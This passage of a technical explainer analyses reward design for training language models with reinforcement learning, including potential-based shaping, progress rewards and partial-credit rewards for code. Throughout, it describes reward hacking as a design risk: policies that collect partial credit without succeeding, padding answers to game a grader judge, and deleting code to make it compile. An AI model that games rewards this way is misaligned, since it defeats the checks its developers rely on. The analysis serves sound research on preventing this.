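Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. An extra reward of any other form may change the best policy unless the designer can make further assumptions about the environment, though it need not do so in every task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the reward changes that leave a particular task's best policies unchanged. A designer who knows a task well can therefore sometimes use a bonus that could change the best policy in another task.

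### The conditions

The guarantee depends on how attempts end. If an attempt can end in several situations and Φ differs between them, the leftover term γᵀΦ(end) rewards the agent for ending in one where Φ is high. A robot that falls over just short of the goal would keep the reward for getting that close. Setting Φ to zero at every ending prevents this, because the last step then subtracts whatever value Φ had reached. Without discounting, any other value would also work if it were the same for every ending, but with discounting, a non-zero value makes this term depend on how long the attempt lasts.

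The factor γ is just as easy to get wrong. If the learner discounts future rewards and the designer uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the learner receives the correct shaping reward plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. This extra term rewards the learner for being in states where Φ is high, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

Φ must also depend only on the situation, and the situation has to include everything that the score uses. Ng, Harada and Russell tested shaping on a grid where an agent must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. With n the number of subgoals completed and t an estimate of the steps needed to reach the final goal directly, one of their potentials was

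Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

Collecting a flag raises this potential by t/5. The state records which flags the agent has collected, so the agent can't earn the reward for the same flag twice.

Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, not that the learner will find it, or find it sooner. In the mountain-car task from the previous section, the negative distance to the hilltop is a valid potential, but it penalizes the car for backing up the opposite slope, which the car must do to gain speed. This can steer early exploration away from the best policy. Height is a better choice because it rewards the car for climbing either side.

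Many reinforcement learners store Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward for each action in each situation. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial Q-values include the potential. For these learners, the potential is a first guess about which situations are promising. The ideal guess is the true value of each situation under the best policy. With that potential, the best achievable future reward after shaping is zero everywhere, and the agent can recognise a mistake from the next reward. A designer who could calculate this potential would already have solved the task, so in practice Φ is an approximation. In a simpler grid experiment, moves went in the intended direction about 80% of the time, so Ng, Harada and Russell divided the number of squares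 to the goal by 0.8 and used the negative of the result as the potential.

Some advice is also hard to express as a score for situations. "Push left when the pole leans left" is about actions, so a designer would have to turn it into a statement about which positions are good. Jeon, Heim and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that well-designed shaping can make learning much faster, while naive rewards can conflict with the intended behaviour and make a robot move erratically. If no useful measure of progress is available, a designer can use hindsight relabelling, which treats the place a failed attempt reached as if it had been the goal.

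### One reward per answer

Without discounting, potential-based shaping doesn't change the advantages when a language model is trained using GRPO with one reward per answer. The shaping terms telescope, adding −Φ(start) to each answer's total reward. All the answers in a group start from the same question, so they have the same Φ(start), and subtracting the group mean removes it. The answers in an all-wrong group are therefore still tied.

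In the task with three behaviours from the first section, let Φ be 0 at the start, 0.5 once the agent has finished the first stage, and 0 at the end. An attempt that gets halfway earns 0.5 when it finishes the first stage and loses 0.5 when it ends in failure, for a total of 0. A solved attempt earns 0.5, then 1 − 0.5 at the end, for a total of 1. An attempt that gets stuck earns nothing. These totals equal the binary reward, so only the rewards along the way distinguish an attempt that gets halfway from one that gets stuck.

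Safe shaping therefore has no effect once the step rewards are added up at the end, so it can't break ties between whole attempts. It can only help a learner that uses the step rewards separately, for example by crediting the first stage when the agent finishes it.

Partial credit that an attempt keeps after failing breaks ties, because it amounts to a potential that isn't zero at the end, but it also changes the goal. Suppose one policy always gets halfway and never solves the task, while another solves it 40% of the time and otherwise gets stuck before halfway. With half a point for getting halfway and one point for solving the task, the first policy earns 0.5 on average and the second earns 0.4, so training favours the policy that never succeeds. This won't happen in every task, since getting halfway is often a step towards full success. But the theorem doesn't rule it out, whether the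 credit comes from a distance, a rubric or the share of tests that a program passes.

### Progress rewards for reasoning

A chain of reasoning has no obvious distance to the goal, but the chance of reaching the right answer from the current point is a natural potential. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes setting each step's reward to the change in this chance. If 20% of continuations succeed before a step and 60% succeed after it, the reward is +0.4. The process reward models described earlier usually score whether a step is correct. Here, a correct step can still get no reward, for instance if it only restates the question.

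Consider a wrong answer with four steps. The chance of success starts at 0.2, rises to 0.6 and then to 0.8, drops to 0.1 when the model makes a mistake, and ends at 0 with the wrong final answer:

| Step | Chance before | Chance after | The step's own progress | Progress from this step to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Useful | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2. Useful | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
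| 3. Mistake | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| 4. Wrong answer | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The four progress rewards add up to −0.2. In general, they add up to the final result, 1 or 0, minus the chance of success at the start. The term left over at the end is not always zero, but this does no harm because that term is the true reward. As before, the total for the whole answer contains nothing beyond the binary reward.

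The last two columns show two ways of assigning credit. A learner can credit each step with only its own progress, or with the total progress from that step to the end, as *DeepSeekMath* does with its normalised step rewards. The second method gives step 2 a credit of −0.6, although it was a good step, because this attempt went wrong later. The two methods agree on average over many attempts. After step 2, 80% of continuations succeed and give it +0.4, while 20% fail and give it −0.6, so its average credit is +0.2, the same as its own progress. The first method gives +0.2 in a single attempt, so it is much less noisy.

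Rewarding progress could reduce the problem of penalised near misses from the previous section. The answer that counted only eight odd primes below 30 would get credit for the steps that made a correct result more likely and a penalty for the step that left out 29.

### Who should finish the solution?

The chance of success from a partial solution depends on which policy continues from it. *Rewarding Progress* argues that this should be a different policy from the one in training, and calls it the prover.

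When progress is measured by the policy's own chances of success, a step's progress is its advantage, which the ordinary policy gradient already estimates from final results. Adding exact progress rewards of this kind to the final reward therefore makes the average update larger without changing its direction. These rewards can reduce noise, but they don't add a new reason to prefer one step over another. Measuring progress by the chances of success of a different policy, called the prover, can add such a reason.

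The other reason is the spread of the scores. In this made-up example, three policies of different strength finish the same partial solutions to a hard problem:

| Who finishes | Chance before the step | After a useful step | After a bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak policy | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| A moderately strong prover | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| A very strong prover | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

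The weak policy almost always fails, so useful and bad steps look nearly the same. The very strong prover almost always succeeds, even after a bad step, because it can correct the mistake or start again. Only the moderate prover separates the steps clearly. A prover can also be misleading if its abilities differ too much from the policy's, since a step may set up a method that only the prover can complete.

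*Rewarding Progress* trains networks called process advantage verifiers to predict progress, which avoids running a prover at every step. In test-time search, where scores help to choose among candidate solutions, these verifiers were more than 8% more accurate than outcome reward models, which judge only the finished answer, and used computing power 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently. The paper also reports that suitable provers improve exploration in reinforcement learning. The search results support the idea that progress scores pick out promising partial solutions. They are weaker evidence about training, because search doesn't change the policy and because developers who train on maths problems can often check the final answer directly instead of using an outcome reward model.

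### When the estimate of progress is wrong

Measuring progress by sampling takes many continuations. Suppose a step raises the true chance of success from about 0.50 to 0.55. With 64 continuations from each position, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the step will appear to lower the chance of success about 29% of the time. Cutting this to about 2% takes 800 continuations per position, or 8,000 for a single answer with ten steps.

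A trained network takes much less compute to run, but its errors can be systematic. For example, a network might overrate confident language, so that a confident sentence raises its estimated chance of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.7 while the true chance stays at 0.5. The effect on the policy depends on how the learner assigns credit. If each step gets only its own progress, the confident sentence earns +0.2 every time, and the policy learns to sound confident. The offsetting losses fall on later steps, when half of the answers turn out to be wrong. If each step gets all the progress from there to the end, the sentence earns +0.5 when the answer is right and −0.5 when it is wrong, which averages to zero.

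The second method avoids this error because most of the estimates cancel, leaving each step's credit equal to the final result minus the estimate before the step. That estimate doesn't depend on the step being judged, so it can serve as a baseline without biasing the credit, even if it is wrong. However, the credit is noisy because it again depends on how the whole attempt turns out. Designers therefore have to choose between precise credit that includes the network's errors and noisy credit that is right on average.

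The cancellation works only if every progress reward is the difference between two values of one fixed score. A network that predicts progress directly, as a process advantage verifier does, may not meet this condition. If it wrongly gives +0.02 to each harmless restatement of an earlier result, 30 restatements earn 0.6, more than either useful step in the four-step example. If the rewards were instead differences in a single score between 0 and 1, restatements could raise the total only until the score reached 1, and the final result would cancel the gain.

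If the reward ignores negative progress, a model can gain by losing ground and regaining it, as the bicycle did by riding in circles. For example, a mistake might lower the model's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2, and correcting it might bring the chance back to 0.5. The two changes add up to zero, but if only improvements count, the model earns 0.3 each time it makes and corrects such a mistake.

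Normalisation can cause a similar problem even when the estimates are accurate. *DeepSeekMath* normalises step rewards by subtracting the average of all the step rewards in a group and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose every answer in a group is wrong, each has ten steps, and the chance of success at the start was 0.2. The average progress per step is −0.02, so a step that changes nothing gets +0.02 before the division. This rewards padding an answer with empty steps. In a group that does better than expected, the average is positive and empty steps are penalised. A developer can avoid both effects by not subtracting the average, or by comparing the answers' total rewards before dividing the credit among their steps.

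## Partial credit for programs that fail some tests

Programming problems allow an unusually direct comparison of graded and binary rewards, because both can be computed from the same test results. Each problem comes with a set of tests, and each test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should produce. The pass-rate reward is the share of tests a program passes, while the binary reward is given only if the program passes all of them.

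The pass rate on its own has seldom beaten the binary reward. Partial credit has done better when programs almost never passed every test, or when researchers changed how much each test counted.

### Similarity to a human repair

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on the public record of past software repairs on GitHub. The model read a bug report and the relevant files, then proposed a patch (a set of code changes). The researchers compared each patch with the one that the project's developers had accepted. They did not run tests, because real software projects are often expensive or impossible to run automatically. A reply in the wrong format earned −1. Any other reply earned the textual similarity of the two patches, a number from 0 to 1 that a standard Python function calculates.

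In a second run with the same set-up, a patch earned 1 if it matched the human patch exactly and 0 otherwise. This reward still averaged about zero at the end of training, because developers can fix the same bug in many ways. Both models learned the required format about equally well, because the formatting penalty gave well and badly formatted attempts different rewards in both runs. But once every attempt in a group was well formatted, exact match usually gave them all the same score.

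Training on similarity made the model better at repairs. Given the right files and one try, it fixed 34.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, while a model trained on worked examples fixed 29.6%. The untrained model fixed 5.4%, partly because only 12.2% of its answers had the right format.

This is good evidence for a graded reward over an exact-match reward, but not over a binary reward based on tests. Exact match rejects correct patches that differ from the human one, while tests would accept them. A similarity reward can also score a correct patch below a wrong one. Suppose the human patch contains the line `if x >= 0:`. For whole numbers, `if x > -1:` is equivalent, while `if x <= 0:` is wrong. Compared character by character with the human line, the correct alternative has a similarity of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.9. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep a model from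 exploring other solutions that work equally well.

Rewards that don't require running code remain attractive because running it is slow. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Nemotron-Cascade* that checking a maths answer is orders of magnitude faster than checking a program. For software repair, they use a reward model that scores fixes without running them. Their models with 8 and 14 billion parameters gained 11.1 and 8.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. These gains come from a series of training stages, including ones for human preferences, maths and contest programming, so they don't show how much the repair reward contributed.

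### Pass rates against all-or-nothing tests

Li and colleagues compared the two test-based rewards while holding everything else fixed. They trained three open models on 3,521 programming problems and tested them on 403 others. Each run had 768 updates, each using 64 problems with 16 attempts per problem. They left out the KL penalty, so a tied group had no effect on the model.

The table shows pass@1, the chance that a single attempt passes every test, and pass@16, the share of problems that at least one of 16 attempts solves.

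| Model and method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With GRPO, the DeepSeek model learned faster at first from pass rates than from binary rewards, but the binary run caught up. The early lead was much smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO enlarges the reward differences between partly correct programs while fully correct ones are still scarce, because it divides by the standard deviation and RLOO does not.

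By the end of training, the binary reward matched or beat the pass-rate reward on nearly every average, but no single gap is decisive. In the DeepSeek model's GRPO runs, 15 test problems were solvable only after binary training and 8 only after pass-rate training. If the two rewards were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The binary reward led on pass@16 in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 points, but these comparisons use the same test problems, so they are not independent.

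The results on the training problems are more informative, and they show that partial credit did not lead the model to solve a new set of problems. Both trained models solved the same 2,650 of the 3,521 problems and failed on the same 774. Of the other 97, one model solved 52 and the other solved 45. If ties had kept the binary run from learning hard problems, the pass-rate run should have solved more of them.

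Li and colleagues also tried two refinements on the DeepSeek model with GRPO. The first gave harder tests more weight, approximating a design that Xiaomi had used for its MiMo model but had not published in full. It reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16. The second used pass rates for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as binary training from the start. The researchers used the same training settings throughout and did not tune them for each reward.

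### Nearly right and right

The arithmetic of GRPO suggests one reason why a pass-rate reward might end up behind. Suppose a problem has 100 tests. In a group of eight programs, four pass everything, three fail a single test and one crashes on every test:

| Programs | Advantage, binary | Advantage, pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four that pass 100 tests | +1.00 | +0.39 |
| Three that pass 99 tests | −1.00 | +0.36 |
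| One that passes none | −1.00 | −2.65 |

Under the pass-rate reward, the update mostly discourages crashing and hardly favours the correct programs over the nearly correct ones. Without the crash, GRPO would have enlarged the 0.01 gap to full size, so the problem depends on which other programs are in the group. Giving failed attempts partial credit also changes the objective that the policy is trained to maximise, as the previous section explained. Either effect may have caused the small deficits in the table, but Li and colleagues measured neither.

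### Where the updates point

Li and colleagues first ruled out the simpler explanation that the pass rate is almost binary because programs tend to pass or fail all their tests together. Among the groups whose scores differed, 77.5% contained three or more different scores. Of the programs in these groups, 47.2% scored between 0 and 1.

The researchers then tested whether the updates made correct programs more likely. They took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and selected problems on which all 16 attempts had failed. Partial credit should help most with these problems, because a binary reward produces no update for them. The researchers kept the 392 problems for which DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, wrote a program that passed every test. For each problem, they applied one small GRPO update based on the 16 failed attempts, then measured the change in the log-probability of the correct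 program.

The change was usually close to zero. When the researchers added a rewritten version of the correct program to the group, the probability of the original rose noticeably under both rewards. This shows that the method can detect a helpful update, although few additions would help more than a rewrite of the measured program. The probe also tracks only one correct program per problem, written by another model, so it would miss an update that made a different correct program more likely.

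Li and colleagues then applied the update for one attempt at a time. In many of the 20 groups they examined this way, some updates raised the probability of the correct program and others lowered it, so combining them cancelled much of the effect.

In one of their examples, the task is to build a grid in which each cell holds the remainder when the product of all the *other* cells in the original grid is divided by 12,345. A brute-force program that divided enormous whole numbers passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, which earned it a high advantage. Another program contained a logical error and passed fewer tests, but the researchers considered it closer to a proper solution. The update therefore made the brute-force program more likely and the other program less likely.

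To see how common such cases are, they asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare every failed program with the correct one. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and needed only a small repair, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on shortcuts that fit the tests, or was too slow. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds. In 116 of these (36.5%), the harmful program with the highest pass rate beat the best helpful one. In the rest, the best helpful program did at least as well, so the pass rate is a useful but unreliable guide to progress.

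In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one. This figure is less reliable than the 36.5% figure. When the researchers varied the judge's instructions and tried GPT-5.4 as the judge, the share of conflicting groups ranged from 21.5% to 57.5%, with the original set-up at the top end, while the 36.5% figure ranged only from 28.8% to 37.4%. The original judge could see each program's pass rate, and hiding it lowered the share of conflicting groups to 41.9%. A group also counts as conflicting even if only two of its 16 programs fit the description, so the share is a poor measure of how much of the update cancels.

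The labels also do not measure how a program affects training. A slow but correct method could be a useful step toward a fast one, even though the analysis counts it as harmful.

### Too many easy tests

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, blame a different feature of pass rates, the large number of easy tests. They call a test easy if more than 80% of the policy's programs pass it. For 53% of the problems in TACO, a collection of programming tasks, over 90% of the tests were easy for Qwen3-8B before training. The same was true of 58% and 57% of the problems in two other collections. Training made the imbalance worse, because many tests of medium difficulty became easy.

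According to Wang and colleagues, easy tests inflate the group's average reward, so a program rises above the average mostly by passing more easy tests than the other programs in the group. But the group average is only a baseline, which does not change the direction of the average update. The numbers of easy and hard tests matter because they affect the rewards themselves. Suppose a problem has 100 easy tests that 95% of programs pass and 10 hard tests that 20% pass. If test results are independent, the easy tests contribute three times as much variance to the pass rate as the hard ones. A single bug often makes a program fail many easy tests at once, which can raise this ratio. It would be about 30 if all the easy tests passed or failed together, and so did all the hard ones.

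The method that Wang and colleagues propose, VeRPO (Verifiable Dense Reward Policy Optimization), gives each test its own weight:

weight = exp(−2ρ) / N

Here ρ is the share of the group's programs that pass the test, and N is roughly the number of tests in the same problem with a similar ρ. The numerator gives harder tests more weight. It is 0.67 for a test that 20% of programs pass and 0.15 for one that 95% pass. Dividing by N gives a set of similar tests about as much combined weight as a single test would have. To calculate N, VeRPO adds up all the problem's tests, counting a test fully if its pass rate is the same and less the more its pass rate differs. A program's score is the total weight of the tests it passes.

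Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with the same mixture of 100 easy and 10 hard tests. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. Both would earn 0 under a binary reward.

| Reward | Program A | Program B | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.8 | 15.5 |
| Weighted by difficulty and number | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

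Weighting by difficulty alone still leaves A ahead, because 90 small weights add up to more than 5 large ones. The full formula puts B ahead of A and above the average. B may not deserve this, since it fails half of the tests that nearly every other program passes. The formula assumes that passing a test few programs pass is better evidence of progress, and a made-up example can't show whether that is true.

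The weights would greatly reduce the credit for a program like the brute-force one. If 90% of attempts pass the 84 tests that it can finish in time, and 10% pass the remaining 16, it would get about 17% of full marks under VeRPO's formula instead of 84%. But it would still score higher than a promising program with one bug that spoils every output, which would get nothing.

### What the weights added

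VeRPO also keeps a binary reward. In the main experiments, the model had up to four turns per problem. In each turn, it wrote a complete program and saw the results of running it. Each turn gets a separate score from the weighted tests, while the binary reward covers the whole attempt. It is 1 if the model ends with a program that passes every test, multiplied by 0.95 for each turn used. VeRPO subtracts the relevant group average from each score and adds the two resulting advantages, without dividing by the standard deviation.

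Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 problems with ten attempts each, then measured pass@1 on contest problems from the CodeElo benchmark. Ordinary GRPO with a binary reward reached 31.6%. The table shows what happened with different test-level rewards, alone and with VeRPO's binary outcome reward added:

| Test-level reward | Alone | With the binary outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.7% |
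| Pass rate | 29.4% | 35.8% |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 35.2% | 35.1% |
| Weighted by difficulty and number | 37.6% | 40.4% |

The full VeRPO method beat GRPO by 8.8 points, but only part of that gain came from the weighted tests. Without any test-level reward, VeRPO still beat GRPO by 3.1 points, perhaps because of the discount for extra turns. Adding the weighted tests raised the score by another 5.8 points, while adding plain pass rates instead raised it by only 1.1.

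Usually, between 60% and 70% of GRPO's groups were tied. VeRPO kept that share below 25% for most of training. Plain pass rates also reduced it substantially but produced a worse model than the binary reward did, so fewer ties do not explain this ranking.

CodeElo is also the benchmark where the method gained most. Across six benchmarks, the average gain over GRPO was 3.1 points when the model had several turns per problem and 1.3 points when it wrote only one program. In a plot of performance during training, GRPO reaches about 34% on CodeElo by the end, which would shrink the 8.8-point gap to about six. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, VeRPO gained 2.9 points on CodeElo and 6.3 on LiveCodeBench, another set of contest problems. The results appear to come from single training runs, so some of this variation may be chance.

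### Counting up to the first failure

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, found a clear advantage for partial credit using a different way of counting passed tests. They run a problem's tests in order and count how many a program passes before its first failure. Their linear reward is this count divided by the total number of tests, and their preferred reward is the square of that fraction.

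The order of the tests matters a great deal when the reward counts only the tests passed before the first failure. If a program fails only the third of ten tests, its pass rate is 0.9, but its linear reward, the fraction of tests passed before the first failure, is 0.2, and its squared reward is 0.04. A program that passes the first six tests and fails the other four has a pass rate and a linear reward of 0.6, and a squared reward of 0.36. Counting up to the first failure makes sense if later tests build on earlier ones, but it adds noise if the order is arbitrary.

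Squaring moves the reward part of the way towards a binary one. Take a group of eight in which one program passes everything, three get through 80% of the tests before failing and four get through 20%:

| Reward | One at 100% | Three at 80% | Four at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | +1.44 | +0.83 | −0.98 |
| Squared | +1.70 | +0.70 | −0.95 |
| Binary | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

Higher powers would continue in the same direction, since any fraction below 1 shrinks towards zero when the power grows.

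Fu and colleagues trained a newer version of Qwen3-4B with each reward, using GRPO. They tested it on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems, first with a single attempt and then with up to 16 rounds in which the model checked and revised its own program:

| Reward | Set 1, one attempt | Set 2, one attempt | Set 1, with revision | Set 2, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.7% | 55.2% | 71.3% | 62.1% |
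| Binary | 64.2% | 55.4% | 70.6% | 61.4% |
| Linear | 68.2% | 59.9% | 74.0% | 65.1% |
| Squared | 70.4% | 61.6% | 76.0% | 67.8% |

Both graded rewards scored higher than the binary reward in every column of the table. But the binary run barely improved on the untrained model, and with revision it did slightly worse than that model. Binary rewards have worked well for other programming models. In Wang and colleagues' multi-turn experiments, for example, GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on CodeElo from 22.7% to 31.6%. The table therefore shows that partial credit can help when a binary reward fails, but not that it beats a binary reward that works.

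The training data may explain why the binary reward failed. In nearly half of the roughly 8,700 training tasks, the model had to revise one of its own earlier programs, and most of those programs were wrong. Fu and colleagues observe that the model rarely corrects a faulty program without knowing which test failed, so a binary reward would leave many groups tied with every attempt wrong. The batches were also small, with 32 tasks and eight attempts at each, compared with Li and colleagues' 64 problems and 16 attempts at each. Ties probably do more damage in small batches (see the section on tied groups). This explanation fits the results, but Fu and colleagues did not report how often groups tied under each reward.

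### Why weighting helped in one study and not in another

Neither Li and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues found that plain pass rates reliably beat a binary reward. Giving hard tests more weight did not help Li and colleagues' model, but VeRPO's weights brought a clear gain in Wang and colleagues' study.

The best-supported explanation is the correction for the number of tests. Li and colleagues sorted each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard, but did not divide the easy group's weight among its tests. If 90 of 100 tests have the same high pass rate and the other ten a low one, their procedure labels 90 tests easy and ten hard, and the easy tests can still dominate the total. VeRPO's difficulty-only reward is the closest equivalent to this procedure. Combined with the binary outcome, it scored 35.1% on CodeElo, no better than the 35.8% for plain pass rates. Adding the correction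 for the number of tests raised the score to 40.4%. The evidence is not entirely consistent, because without the binary outcome, the difficulty weights alone beat plain pass rates by almost six points.

The binary outcome reward probably contributed as well. It restores the distinction between a correct program and one that fails a single test, which a pass rate almost erases. Adding it raised the CodeElo score by 6.3 points with plain pass rates and by 2.8 points with VeRPO's weights. However, Li and colleagues' two-stage run also ended with a long period of purely binary training, and it only matched the binary baseline. A binary component may therefore keep partial credit from doing harm without making it helpful.

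The effect of training over several turns is harder to assess. When a binary reward covers the whole attempt, a poor first program gets the same advantage as a successful third one. VeRPO scores each program separately, so its reward is dense as well as graded, and some of its gain may come from assigning credit to the right turn. Its average gain was smaller in single-turn training (1.3 points) than in multi-turn training (3.1 points), which fits this explanation. Li and colleagues' models wrote only one program per attempt, so they could not have benefited this way.

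VeRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but this matters less. Adding the division lowered its CodeElo score from 40.4% to 38.1%, and Li and colleagues saw no benefit from pass rates with RLOO, which also omits the division.

The two studies also used different models, problems and group sizes. Neither team trained Li and colleagues' models on single programs using VeRPO's weights, with and without the binary outcome. That experiment would distinguish between most of these explanations.

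## Tying partial credit to full success

Partial credit can teach an agent to collect the credit without finishing the task. The agent that rode its bicycle in circles did this, and a model that writes programs can do the same by learning to write programs that pass most tests but never all. Designers can prevent this by shrinking partial credit, capping it, withholding it until the main result is correct, or removing it partway through training.

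### A safe program and a risky one

Suppose a programming problem pays

reward = L × g + (1 − L) × s

Here g is the share of tests that a program passes, s is 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise, and L is the weight on partial credit. A model can write two kinds of program. The safe kind handles only the common cases, so it always passes exactly 90% of the tests. The risky kind attempts a full solution. It passes all the tests 30% of the time and 20% of them otherwise.

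| Weight L | Average reward, safe | Average reward, risky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

In every row, a program that passes all the tests earns 1, more than any failed program can earn. But ranking full success highest is not enough, because training raises the average reward, and at L = 0.5 the safe program has the higher average although it never works.

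In this example the risky program comes out ahead once L falls below 0.39. That threshold depends on how often the risky program succeeds:

| Success rate of the risky program | L must be below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.63 |
| 30% | 0.39 |
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 1% | 0.014 |

Partial credit is most useful on problems that the model rarely solves, but it must also be smallest on those problems.

The same reasoning gives a rule for capping partial credit, whatever the measure of progress. Suppose full success earns 1 and a failed attempt earns between 0 and c. A policy that never succeeds averages at most c, and a policy with success rate p averages at least p. If c is below p, the policy that sometimes succeeds always has the higher average reward. SWE-TRACE's reward for software repair, described earlier, doesn't guarantee this. With γ at 0.6, an agent that fixed no bugs but got perfect rubric scores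 would earn 0.4, while one that fixed half of its bugs with very poor rubric scores would earn only 0.3.

These averages predict the direction of training if the learner only subtracts the group mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which weakens the protection. In a group of four safe and four risky programs, all four risky ones fail together 24% of the time. Each safe program then gets an advantage of +1 and each risky one −1, however small L is. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the risky programs' advantage at L = 0.2 is only about +0.01, although their average reward is almost twice as high as the safe programs'. It is +0.37 without partial credit, but only about +0.13 when L is tiny but not zero. A small weight or a low cap therefore works better in a method without this division.

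### Credit for getting further before a crash

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) used a reward with a very low cap. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs for Kaggle's online machine learning competitions. Each program has to import libraries, load the data, build a model, train it and make predictions on test data. If only the predictions count, a program that crashes while loading the data gets the same reward as one that does everything right but saves its output in the wrong place.

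A program that fails earns −10, plus 0.1 for each stage it reaches. A program that produces a valid submission earns its competition score, usually between −1 and 1. If each of the five stages counts once, a failed program can earn at most −9.5. An agent whose programs always crash at the last stage would then earn less on average than one whose programs score 0 in 6% of attempts and fail immediately in the rest.

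A frozen copy of the original model inserts print statements into a program to show how far it got, such as one that prints "loaded data" after the loading step. A pattern search then looks for these messages in the program's output. Yang and colleagues stress that the agent in training must not insert the statements itself, because it could then earn credit by printing the messages without doing the work. The agent's own code could still print a matching message, so a stricter version would use random markers that the agent can't predict.

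On the three tasks with plotted results, average scores rose faster with partial credit. Without it, training runs more often failed to produce any valid solution. The average counts each invalid program as −10, so it mostly measures how often programs run, not how good their predictions are.

The large penalty for failure can also favour simple, reliable programs over better ones that occasionally crash. A simple program that always scores 0.6 earns more than an ambitious one that scores 0.9 but crashes 5% of the time, which averages about 0.36 after the penalty. The agents did drift towards quick, simple methods such as logistic regression, but Yang and colleagues attribute this to their system collecting more samples from programs that finished quickly. Weighting each update by the program's running time reduced the drift but did not stop it.

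### Mixing a fuzzy and an exact score

OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a worked example for developers, starts with a mixed grader. The model reads a description of a patient and names the most likely outcome or phenomenon in one phrase. The grader gives 85% of the weight to fuzzy matching, which measures how many words the answer shares with the reference, and 15% to an exact match. Using only the exact match would be harsh, since o4-mini before fine-tuning got full marks on only 16 of 100 training examples in one run and lost marks for writing "gallstone ileus" instead of "gall stone ileus".

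In the formula above, this grader has an L of 0.85. Its fuzzy measure gives full marks to an answer that contains all the words of the reference, even if it has others. For example, an answer that added the word "linear" to the name of a type of virus earned 0.85. A model could exploit this by listing several diagnoses. If the list always included the reference answer, the model would earn 0.85 every time. A model that gave one diagnosis and earned about 0.2 when wrong would have to match the reference exactly more than 81% of the time to do better.

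In OpenAI's run with the string grader, the reward stagnated and the model did not exploit the grader. OpenAI then switched to GPT-4.1 as a judge, with instructions to add up separate points for an exact match, a clinical synonym, the right family of diseases and shared terms. Scores rose by as much as 20 to 30 percentage points, but only because the model padded its answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. Where the reference answer was "aspirin", for example, the model specified a chewable tablet with a dose and added a second drug.

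The revised judge assigns each answer one of six levels, from the same concept down to unrelated, and the level determines 90% of the score. The other 10% is string similarity, which falls when the answer contains extra text. Extra terms can no longer earn separate points. In the one run shown, the newly trained model averaged about 0.72 on the test examples with this judge, compared with 0.67 for the untrained model. The same judge supplied the training reward, so these scores are weak evidence of better clinical answers.

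### Paying for quality only when the result is right

A correctness gate gives secondary rewards in full only when the main result is correct. In *CCrepairBench*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used one to train a small Qwen model to repair C++ programs that don't compile. Compiling is easy to check, but a model can make almost any program compile by deleting the faulty part, so the researchers had a large language model judge whether each repair was genuine. To count as genuine, a repair had to keep the program's original function. A genuine repair received 0.5, plus another 0.5 if the program compiled. Any other repair received nothing, even if it compiled.

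They also trained versions with other weights on the judge's verdict:

| Training reward | Genuine repairs | Programs that compile |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.9% | 63.9% |
| Judge's verdict worth 0 | 0.9% | 97.0% |
| Judge's verdict worth 0.1 | 27.6% | 33.5% |
| Judge's verdict worth 0.5 | 70.8% | 81.9% |
| Judge's verdict worth 0.9 | 69.4% | 81.1% |

With the judge's reward at zero, the model learned to delete code, and 96% of its successful compilations came from deletion. Under the published formula, a zero from the judge would also cancel the reward for compiling, so this run must have dropped the gate as well. This is an extreme version of the safe program, because deletion nearly always earned the compilation reward, which a real repair sometimes failed to earn.

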